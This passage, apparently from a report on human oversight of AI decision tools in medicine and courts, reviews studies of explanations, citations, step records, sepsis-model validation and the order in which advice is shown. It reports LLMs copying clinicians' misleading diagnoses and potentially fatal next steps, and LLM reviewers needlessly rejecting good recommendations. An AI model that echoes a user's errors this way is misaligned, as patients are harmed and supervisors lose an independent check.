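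The quality of GPT-4's advice also differed between the formats, because the instruction to reason step by step changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a single diagnosis, and its first choice on the ranked list was right in 65%. Some of the 12.2 points may therefore come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step format still came out ahead. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the formats could have made the most difference.

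The list's poor results are harder to explain away, though they rest on only seven cases in which the first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. Doctors are taught to draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon, but a list written by someone else, with a preferred diagnosis at the top, may lead them to settle on one sooner.

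### When an explanation is worth checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest why explanations so often fail to help. People choose, perhaps without much conscious thought, between accepting an answer, using the explanation to check it, and doing the task themselves. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. They will tend to accept the answer when mistakes seem minor and ignore the explanation when mistakes seem serious.

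Some invented figures show how this works. Let a doctor count everything in minutes, including the harm of a missed error:

Expected cost = time spent + (chance of an error × share of errors missed × harm of a missed error)

The tool is wrong 5% of the time. If the doctor redoes the task herself, she takes five minutes and misses 20% of the tool's errors. If she checks the tool's explanation instead, she misses 40% of them, and the time she takes depends on how clear the explanation is.

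| | Time | Cost if a missed error is as bad as 60 lost minutes | Cost if it is as bad as 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept the answer** | 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| **Check a quick explanation** | 1 | 2.2 | 13 |
| **Check a slow explanation** | 4 | 5.2 | 16 |
| **Redo the task** | 5 | 5.6 | 11 |

Both explanations reveal the same errors, but the quick one is the best choice whenever the harm is worth between about 33 and 400 minutes, while the slow one is never the best choice. Instead of reading the slow explanation, she does better to accept the answer if the harm is below 125 minutes and to redo the task if it is above that. The slow explanation becomes worth reading only if the task gets harder. If redoing it took 15 minutes, she should check the slow explanation for any harm between about 133 and 1,100 minutes.

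Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations, and fewer still when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

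A maze suits the argument unusually well because finding a route can take a long time, while checking whether a proposed route runs into a wall takes only seconds. Many professional tasks have no such quick check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the form of explanation. A tool's designer can speed up a slow check with better wording or layout, but cannot create a check where the answer itself is hard to verify.

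The medical results partly fit the argument. Heat maps barely improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy, as one would expect if a surgeon still has to read the highlighted area to know whether the prediction is right. The radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses, each of which needs its own check, accepted the most wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

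Other results fit the argument badly. The step-by-step reasoning gave radiologists something to check, yet they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who had almost nothing to check. The heat maps from Jabbour and colleagues' biased model should have been the ideal case for the argument, because it takes a second to see that a patch lies outside the lungs. Clinicians may well have had to learn what the patch meant first, which would have made the check take more effort. But if any failure can be put down to hidden effort, the argument no longer predicts anything. To test it, researchers would have to measure how long clinicians need to check an explanation, and how many errors the check reveals, before they look at the effect on decisions.

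If a court's risk score comes with an explanation that lists the facts behind it, a judge can compare them with the file in a minute and discover that one of the missed court dates belongs to another man with the same name. This is much less work than assessing the risk herself. But she cannot tell from the list, however well it is laid out, whether the prediction is right.

### Citations

An LLM that cites its sources appears to solve the problem, since looking up a passage is usually quicker than researching the question. In their dermatology experiment, Chanda and colleagues studied what physicians do with such citations. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, gives the passages it finds to an LLM, and shows the user the LLM's answer and the passages it cited.

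Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, they first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and were told to do this even if they thought the answer was wrong. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them whether CORA had been right.

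The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right (the RAIR) and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right (the RSR). These are averages, and the rates differed greatly between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not.

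| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| **RAIR** | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| **RSR** | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA, and in 2 of 25 cases without apparent support.

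Three physicians rated CORA's citations for 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a citation seemed to support its answer and 65.8% of the others, so apparent support was a clue to whether it was right. Support was missing for 13 of its 24 wrong answers and 25 of its 168 right ones. Missing support would make a decent warning light, roughly as good as the one that came on for 60% of errors and 10% of right answers, though with somewhat more false alarms. It would miss the other 11 wrong answers, which looked well supported.

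Physicians seem to have based their decisions on this clue. When CORA's answer appeared to have support, they switched to it in 77% of the cases where it could correct them and 65% of those where it could mislead them. If we convert the figures as in the earlier worked example, their criterion moved from about −0.9 without support, when they were very ready to object, to about 0.6 with it. Their sensitivity in the supported cases was only about 0.3, so they had little ability to tell when the answer was wrong.

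The 92% is also less impressive than it looks. Physicians who saw no support usually kept their own answer whether it was right or wrong, and in 33 of 50 cases they failed to adopt a correct answer from CORA. In all the cases where either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first, the physicians ended up right in 141 of 219. They would have been right in 171 if they had always followed CORA. Still, a physician who abandons a correct diagnosis because of a misleading citation makes an error she would not have made alone, and a clinic may reasonably worry more about such errors.

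These findings have serious limits. The RSR figures rest on just 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer persuasive first and then read the passage generously. In that case the rating would reflect that they were already persuaded, and better citations would not have prevented their error. Every physician saw citations and had a second chance to think, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the citations, from CORA's answer or from reconsidering.

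Chanda and colleagues favour the explanation that physicians mistook relevance for proof. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the drug is best for this patient. They cite earlier work in which people trusted an LLM's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. A judge reviewing a draft ruling runs the same risk. She may see that a cited case exists and concerns bail, and move on without noticing that the court decided it under a different statute.

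Chanda and colleagues propose that a system should flag weak search results, indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. These ideas still need testing. The explicit check may not help, because the physicians in this study had already stopped to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and the misleading passages still persuaded them. A randomised experiment could test whether physicians can learn to tell proof from a mere match in topic. It could pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all.

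### Records of the system's steps

LLM systems that work through a task in stages often return a record of what they did, such as which sources they searched and which requirements they verified. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the LLMs that reviewed such records caught nearly every error, but they rejected more good recommendations as the record grew longer. The experiment therefore did not support the worry that a record full of careful checking will make a supervisor less vigilant, at least for LLMs.

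The experiment had 19 restaurant recommendation tasks, each with several requirements, such as a low price and good service, which the models checked against customer reviews. Every wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement. The researchers varied the record that came with the recommendation, from none to an eight-step account. For wrong recommendations, the eight-step account included a false claim to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed.

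On average, the five models rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when they had no record of steps and 60% when they had a long one. Their sensitivity, or ability to separate bad recommendations from good ones, rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, while their criterion fell from −0.9 to −1.6, which means they objected more readily. The record therefore failed the test in this experiment, although the models had almost no room to get better at catching errors because they caught nearly all of them without it.

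Chen and colleagues calculated that in 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, longer and more detailed records would prevent about seven missed errors but cause about 105 needless rejections. They would be worth having only if a missed error were at least 15 times as bad as a needless rejection.

Much of the needless suspicion arose because the reviews in one version of the experiment did not show which restaurant they were about. This was the stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections in that version. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, the models stopped giving that reason, and with the longest record, the most suspicious model's rate of wrongful rejections fell from 96% to 65%. Longer records still made three of the five models reject more good recommendations. The other two, both from Anthropic, changed little.

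People might become less careful when they read that a system has "verified" something, even though these models did not. They might also do worse when an error is buried in a long file than these models did when given the evidence directly. To test both possibilities, an experiment with doctors or judges would have to include hidden errors.

Similar labels would be useful in a clinic or a court, where a summary of a patient's records should show the source document and date for each statement. It also matters who recorded what the LLM checked. If an LLM drafts a reply to the patient who takes warfarin and adds "checked current medication", the doctor has one more generated statement to verify. If the hospital's software logs the files the LLM opened, and the medication list is not among them, she knows to look it up. The log is less helpful when it includes the list, because an LLM can open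 a file and still miss the warfarin.

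## What a supervisor needs to know about the system as a whole

Confidence scores, explanations and citations can help a supervisor with an individual case. Before she opens the case, she needs a sensible starting level of trust, which depends on facts about the system as a whole. She needs to know what outcome it predicts, what information it uses, whom the developers tested it on and which errors it makes. She also needs to know how well it works at her own hospital or court, which version is running and whether its performance has changed lately. If she is missing any one of these facts, she can make a wrong decision even if the system is working as designed.

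### The outcome it predicts

Developers usually train a system to predict something that an organisation already records, which may not be what the supervisor cares about. Court instruments predict rearrest because nobody has a record of the crimes that went unreported or unsolved. Suppose two men sell drugs equally often, but police patrol one man's street every night and the other's once a month. The first man is more likely to be arrested, so an accurate score will be higher for him. A judge who reads the score as a forecast of crime may detain him and release the other man, although they pose the same danger.

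Health-care cost is an equally poor measure of need. A health system might use predicted costs to choose patients for extra nursing visits. A woman with severe diabetes who can't get time off work to see a doctor has small bills, so her predicted cost is low. If the nurse in charge takes that to mean she is fairly healthy, the visits will go to somebody who is less sick but has larger bills.

Experts sometimes disagree about the outcome itself. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and no single test determines who has it. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) points out that the definition for children requires a suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor ordered a laboratory test for infection. A model trained on such records may learn the doctors' mistakes as well as the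 signs of the disease.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. The model, from the health-record software supplier Epic Systems, gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. They call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Across 198,494 visits to nine hospitals, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three standard definitions they used, so two hospitals could report quite different figures for the same model.

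### The information it uses

A supervisor who doesn't know a system's inputs can't tell which of her observations add information the system lacks. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. A model that uses only current measurements will make the same prediction for both. A doctor who has watched them all night knows which one is getting worse, but if she assumes that the score already reflects the trend, she may leave that patient on an ordinary ward.

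Inputs can also be missing. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a complete blood count is available, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). At the four health systems studied, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count. A nurse who doesn't know this could be reassured by the absence of an alert and make such a patient wait.

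Some inputs come from the supervisor herself. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who prescribed them on a hunch might then have seen a higher score and taken it as independent support, when it partly reflected her own opinion.

### The people the developers tested it on

An alert is less likely to be correct where the condition is rare. This is why the tool's alerts in the earlier example were usually right in an emergency department, where 20% of patients had the condition, and usually wrong in a clinic, where 2% did. The table gives the counts behind that example. The tool's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears) are both 90%.

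| Per 1,000 patients | Emergency department (20%) | Clinic (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Have the condition** | 200 | 20 |
| **Have it and get a flag** | 180 | 18 |
| **Don't have it but get a flag** | 80 | 98 |
| **Flags that are right** | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

A doctor who has learned in the emergency department that flags are usually right, and then starts work at the clinic, will treat many healthy people if she acts on each flag as she used to. She can adjust with a short formula:

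Odds after a flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For this tool the multiplier is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. A flag therefore raises the odds of the condition from 1:4 to 9:4 in the emergency department and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the clinic. The multiplier is the same whatever a patient's starting odds, so she can also use it for someone whose symptoms make the condition more likely than average.

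That calculation assumes that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they often differ. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis under the definition that gave the overall AUROC of 0.89. Telling a sprained ankle from sepsis is fairly easy, so including such patients raises the overall figure. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A ward doctor who knows only the overall figure may stop looking for sepsis too soon when a patient's score is low.

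### Its errors, by type and by group

At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, more than 99% of the patients whose scores stayed below the alert threshold did not have sepsis. That figure is high largely because only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues had set the threshold to catch 60% of the cases, so the model missed the other 40%.

Of every 1,000 patients, 18 had sepsis. Roughly 950 patients set off no alert, and about seven of them had sepsis. The absence of an alert therefore lowered a patient's risk only from 1.8% to about 0.8%. A doctor who has heard only that 99% of patients without an alert don't have sepsis might cancel a blood test that the patient's symptoms justified.

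A system can also make more errors for some patients than for others. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88 for patients whom triage nurses classed as urgent, but only 0.74 for those in the highest class, who needed immediate attention. A doctor who trusts a low score equally in both groups will be wrong more often about the patients who most urgently need care. The difference by race was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the frequency of sepsis in each group would explain.

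### What a vendor claims and what a hospital finds

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the best-known case of a tool that did worse in a hospital than its vendor had reported. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model set off alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. A doctor who trusted Epic's figures and looked for sepsis only after an alert would have overlooked those patients. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

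Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap between their figure and Epic's in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a health-policy institute at the university. Epic had done its arithmetic correctly, but it had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Epic's figure didn't measure what a doctor would want to know, which is whether the model can warn her about something she hasn't noticed.

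Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once.

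Epic released a second version in 2022. Its developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each health system can retrain it on its own records. Epic reports an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 visits. The vendor's claim and the outside measurements now roughly agree, although the details still differ a lot from place to place.

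| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Patients with sepsis** | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| **Score that catches 60% of cases** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **False alarms among patients without sepsis** | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| **Alerts that are right** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A score of 20 is unremarkable at Emory but well above the threshold at Michigan, so a doctor who moves from Emory to Michigan might ignore it. The base-rate formula also explains why the table shows alerts being right less often at MetroHealth than in Oregon, even though an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth and by only five in Oregon. Sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

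Researchers have also begun to measure performance more strictly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version of the sepsis model has an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every score counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing its scores to clinicians, so that its alerts could not influence who received a diagnosis. When they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of precision improved. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they compared the model with clinicians' first signs of suspicion. These last two studies leave it unsettled how much warning the model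 adds, and neither shows whether it saves lives.

### Its version and recent changes

In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations were using the second version of the model, while more than 100 still used the first. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on the same patients, between 7% and 14% of the first version's alerts were right, about half the rate of the second. A doctor who has read the second version's results but works at a hospital that uses the first will give its alerts too much weight, and may start treatment when she would otherwise have waited for a test result.

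Hospitals that retrain the model on their own records end up with different models under the same name, so the version number is not enough to identify one. A useful notice would also give the date of the last training, the patients whose records the hospital used, and the kinds of cases the new model handles better or worse than the old one.

Performance can also change without an update. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version before and after Covid-19 arrived. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 case, the hospitals had alerts for 9% of their patients each day. Three weeks after it, they had alerts for 21%. The total number of alerts had risen by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about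 how many they were getting.

The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may not have been mistakes. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. But hospitals had built many of their sepsis routines around bacterial infections, so a nurse who followed them after every alert could have started the wrong treatment for a patient with Covid-19.

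Individual nurses and doctors don't see enough patients to notice most changes of this kind, so they depend on whoever reviews the results in bulk, such as the safety officer in Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, to warn them promptly. A dated notice that nothing has changed would also be useful. Dutta and colleagues checked for drift weekly for more than five months and found none.

### What supervisors ask for

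Pathologists who tried an AI assistant asked for many of the same facts. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 of them before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "subjective point-of-view". They compared this with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion. For example, a pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to call borderline tissue cancerous will give that colleague's cancer diagnoses slightly less weight. The study predates the current generation of models, but the questions apply equally to an LLM. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, wrote that researchers still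 knew too little about how to introduce AI systems to users without technical training.

People who have to check a lot of AI output ask for similar things. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 students and researchers had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most of them began by regrading every answer, which they found frustrating and inefficient. They later thought it would be better to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and check the answers it was most likely to have graded wrongly. They asked for accuracy figures, confidence scores and a clearer account of their own role. One participant found it hard to focus on overseeing the system because they knew so little about it.

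However, giving people what they ask for may not improve their decisions. Some participants also wanted the system to behave like a human colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias. Neither the workshops nor the interviews with pathologists tested whether the requested information helped anyone catch more errors.

### Teaching people where a system fails

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites a 2019 study in which a system's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the system at work. This is one reason to train people with examples instead of giving them a single accuracy figure.

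Mozannar and colleagues had online workers answer questions about written passages with an AI system's help. During training, participants answered a question, learned whether they and the system had been right, and saw what similar questions had in common. They then wrote their own rule for when to trust the system. The researchers chose the training questions with an algorithm based on the assumption that people treat a new case like the most similar ones they remember. About half of the participants correctly worked out where the system failed, and they did better afterwards. They may have been more attentive to begin with, so the training may not fully explain the difference.

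Since so many people drew the wrong lesson, a later paper tested teaching them directly when to rely on an AI system. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues first recorded how people decided with and without the system. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on it too much or too little, and an LLM described each group in plain words. Training with these descriptions raised people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in poor-quality images by 5.2%, but had no effect on multiple-choice questions. Showing people a recommendation about whether to rely on the system, without any training, made their answers to those questions worse.

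The difference may be because anybody can see that an image is dark or blurred, whereas it is harder to tell that a question belongs to a type the system gets wrong. If so, training should work best when supervisors can easily recognise the kinds of case the system gets wrong. A doctor could easily follow the rule "don't rely on the tool for scans from the new scanner", but to follow the rule "don't rely on it for thin bleeds", she would have to find the bleed first. This remains a guess, because neither experiment involved decisions about patients or defendants.

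### What suppliers have to disclose

Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers much of what a supervisor needs to know, at least on paper. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, suppliers will have to provide instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also cover maintenance, software updates and any changes the supplier planned in advance. When appropriate, they must describe the input data, the training and testing data, and the system's performance for particular groups of people. The phrase "when appropriate" leaves suppliers some room to omit the facts about groups and test populations that caused trouble in the sepsis examples.

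The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a doctor or judge may never read them. Article 13 also doesn't require the supplier to measure the system's accuracy at each customer's site.

Public summaries of medical devices give less information. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a manufacturer's summary for most of the AI devices it clears. The summary describes the device and its intended use, compares it with a similar device already on the market and outlines the tests that support the comparison. The rules don't require separate results for each group of patients or each hospital. The summary describes the device at the time of clearance, but manufacturers can make some later changes without applying again, so a doctor may be reading about an older version than the one she is using.

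A doctor at Michigan could not have learned from either kind of document that a score of 14 at her hospital corresponds to 37 at Emory. Only the hospital can work that out, by following up its own patients, and seeing the result next to the score would help her most.

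## Which cases the supervisor sees, and in what order

A hospital that has an accurate tool and has told its doctors where the tool fails must still decide whether a doctor sees the tool's answer before or after she reads the scan, and whether she reads every scan or only some. These choices affect how many errors she catches, even though they change neither the tool nor what she knows about it.

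### Three orders

If the tool answers first, the doctor can go straight to the area it marked on the scan, which saves effort. But she may anchor on its answer and make a mistake she would not have made alone. If she reads the scan first and treats the tool as a second opinion, she has to do a full reading every time. Her first answer is her own, though she may cling to it when the tool is right. In a third arrangement, she and the tool read the scan independently, and someone else resolves their disagreements.

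Breast screening already uses the third arrangement with two people. In Germany's programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that added an AI system as a third independent reader, whose results the two radiologists did not see. Any mammogram the system scored above a set level went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists alone. *Bridging Pixels and Practice*, a review, reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI system also raised detection.

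Independence matters because a shared error causes no disagreement. In the earlier worked example, the tool was right on 90% of head scans, the doctor on 80%, and their errors were independent, so they disagreed on 26 scans in 100. If a second doctor settles those and is right 80% of the time, final accuracy is 92.8%. If the first doctor instead sees the tool's answer before she reads the scan, and adopts it in half the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, the second doctor has only 13 disagreements to settle and accuracy falls slightly, to 91.4%. But the tool and the first doctor now agree on a wrong answer for six scans in 100 instead of two, and the second doctor never sees those.

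Discussing a disagreement to settle it can lose the benefit of the independent judgments that produced it. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites work on groups of AI agents in which pressure to reach a consensus suppressed a correct minority view. A radiologist who disagrees with two confident colleagues may well feel the same pressure.

### A trial of first and second opinions

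Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the first two orders. They built a diagnostic assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it with 70 US physicians in December 2024 and January 2025. One group saw the assistant's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references such as Google or PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the assistant, read its response, and kept or changed what they had written. In both groups, the assistant could set the two analyses side by side and criticise each diagnosis.

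| | Average score on 254 written cases |
|---|---|
| **Physicians with ordinary references** | 75% |
| **Physicians with the assistant second** | 82% |
| **Physicians with the assistant first** | 85% |
| **Assistant alone (30 responses)** | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 90% for the assistant alone, which seems to be its median of 89.5%. Its lead over the physicians who used it could be due to chance. The three-point difference between the two orders (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could be too, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But physicians who saw the assistant's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps.

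This result doesn't show that anchoring is harmless. The assistant was much better than the physicians, so any arrangement that made them follow it more would probably have raised their scores. The researchers didn't plant errors in the assistant's responses, and physicians in the assistant-first group recorded no answer before seeing the assistant's, so nobody knows how many correct diagnoses they gave up. In the other group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after physicians saw the assistant's response, though some of those gains may have come from thinking about the case again.

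Answering first also took longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631, though that difference could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

### When the second opinion has read the first

The order also affected the assistant. Its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not seen them and 48% when it had.

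Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in 21 versions of eight models, some run at several settings, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version analysed a case first without clinician input, then with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps attached. Attaching an expert's list raised the share of responses that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses from 65.8% to 93.5%.

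The expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, and the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often after seeing the list. Some of that gain came from copying. Lopez and colleagues also wrote misleading lists that left out the right diagnosis, which made the models include it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, from 2024, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that expert raters thought could kill a patient.

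A doctor who doesn't know about this copying will overestimate how strongly the model's agreement supports her answer. Say she is 80% sure that a scan shows no bleed, and she asks a model that is right 90% of the time. If it answers independently and agrees, she can be about 97% sure. If it repeats her answer half the time regardless of the scan, she should be only about 87% sure when it agrees. If it always repeats her answer, she learns nothing from its agreement, although the reply may read like a careful second opinion.

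The simplest remedy is to have the software send the model only the case and store the model's answer before showing it the doctor's. A judge who wants an LLM to test her tentative ruling could likewise give it the parties' filings before showing it her draft. Lopez and colleagues found other measures that helped when a model had already seen the clinician's view. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists in the three models they tested. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but this takes much more computation.

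### Live suggestions and advice on request

In a live consultation, an assistant can make suggestions while the doctor is still asking questions, so neither clearly goes first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test of such an assistant with 13 family doctors in Spain, who held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The researchers chose hard cases. In 140 consultations, selected at random, the assistant listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations with the assistant took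 about 11% longer.

The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could separate anchoring on its advice from mistakes that the doctors and the assistant made independently. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for doctors who could not see it. Much of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have happened anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points may reflect over-reliance, but its confidence interval (−2.7 to 36.8) includes zero.

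The doctor and the assistant are likely to make the same mistakes when the assistant's only information is what is said in the consultation. If the doctor never asks about foreign travel, both are likely to miss a case of malaria, unless the assistant prompts her to ask.

The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases and to lower accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest. This pattern may partly result from how Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty, which was by how often the unassisted doctors got each case right. If those doctors got a case wrong more often than usual by chance, it would look both hard and much improved by the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

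In ordinary work, doctors often decide for themselves whether and when to consult an LLM, and how much to ask. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with 2026 models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 US generalist physicians six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The physicians wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The scoring gave more weight to errors that could cause serious harm.

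Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Some never opened the AI tool, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case. They also left out many good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. Their plans combined with all of its recommendations would have scored higher than either alone. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Its system scored 19 points higher on a 100-point scale than the physicians who used it, though employees of the system's developer took part in the study.

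Two people can combine their plans without deciding who was right, which they can't do when they disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis. This should help most when the main danger is leaving something out. In Wu and colleagues' tests of AI systems alone, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hospital could therefore have the doctor and the LLM write separate plans, then ask the doctor to accept or reject each item that appears only in the LLM's. She would still have to check these items, because adding them all would also add the harmful ones.

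### Making people answer first or wait

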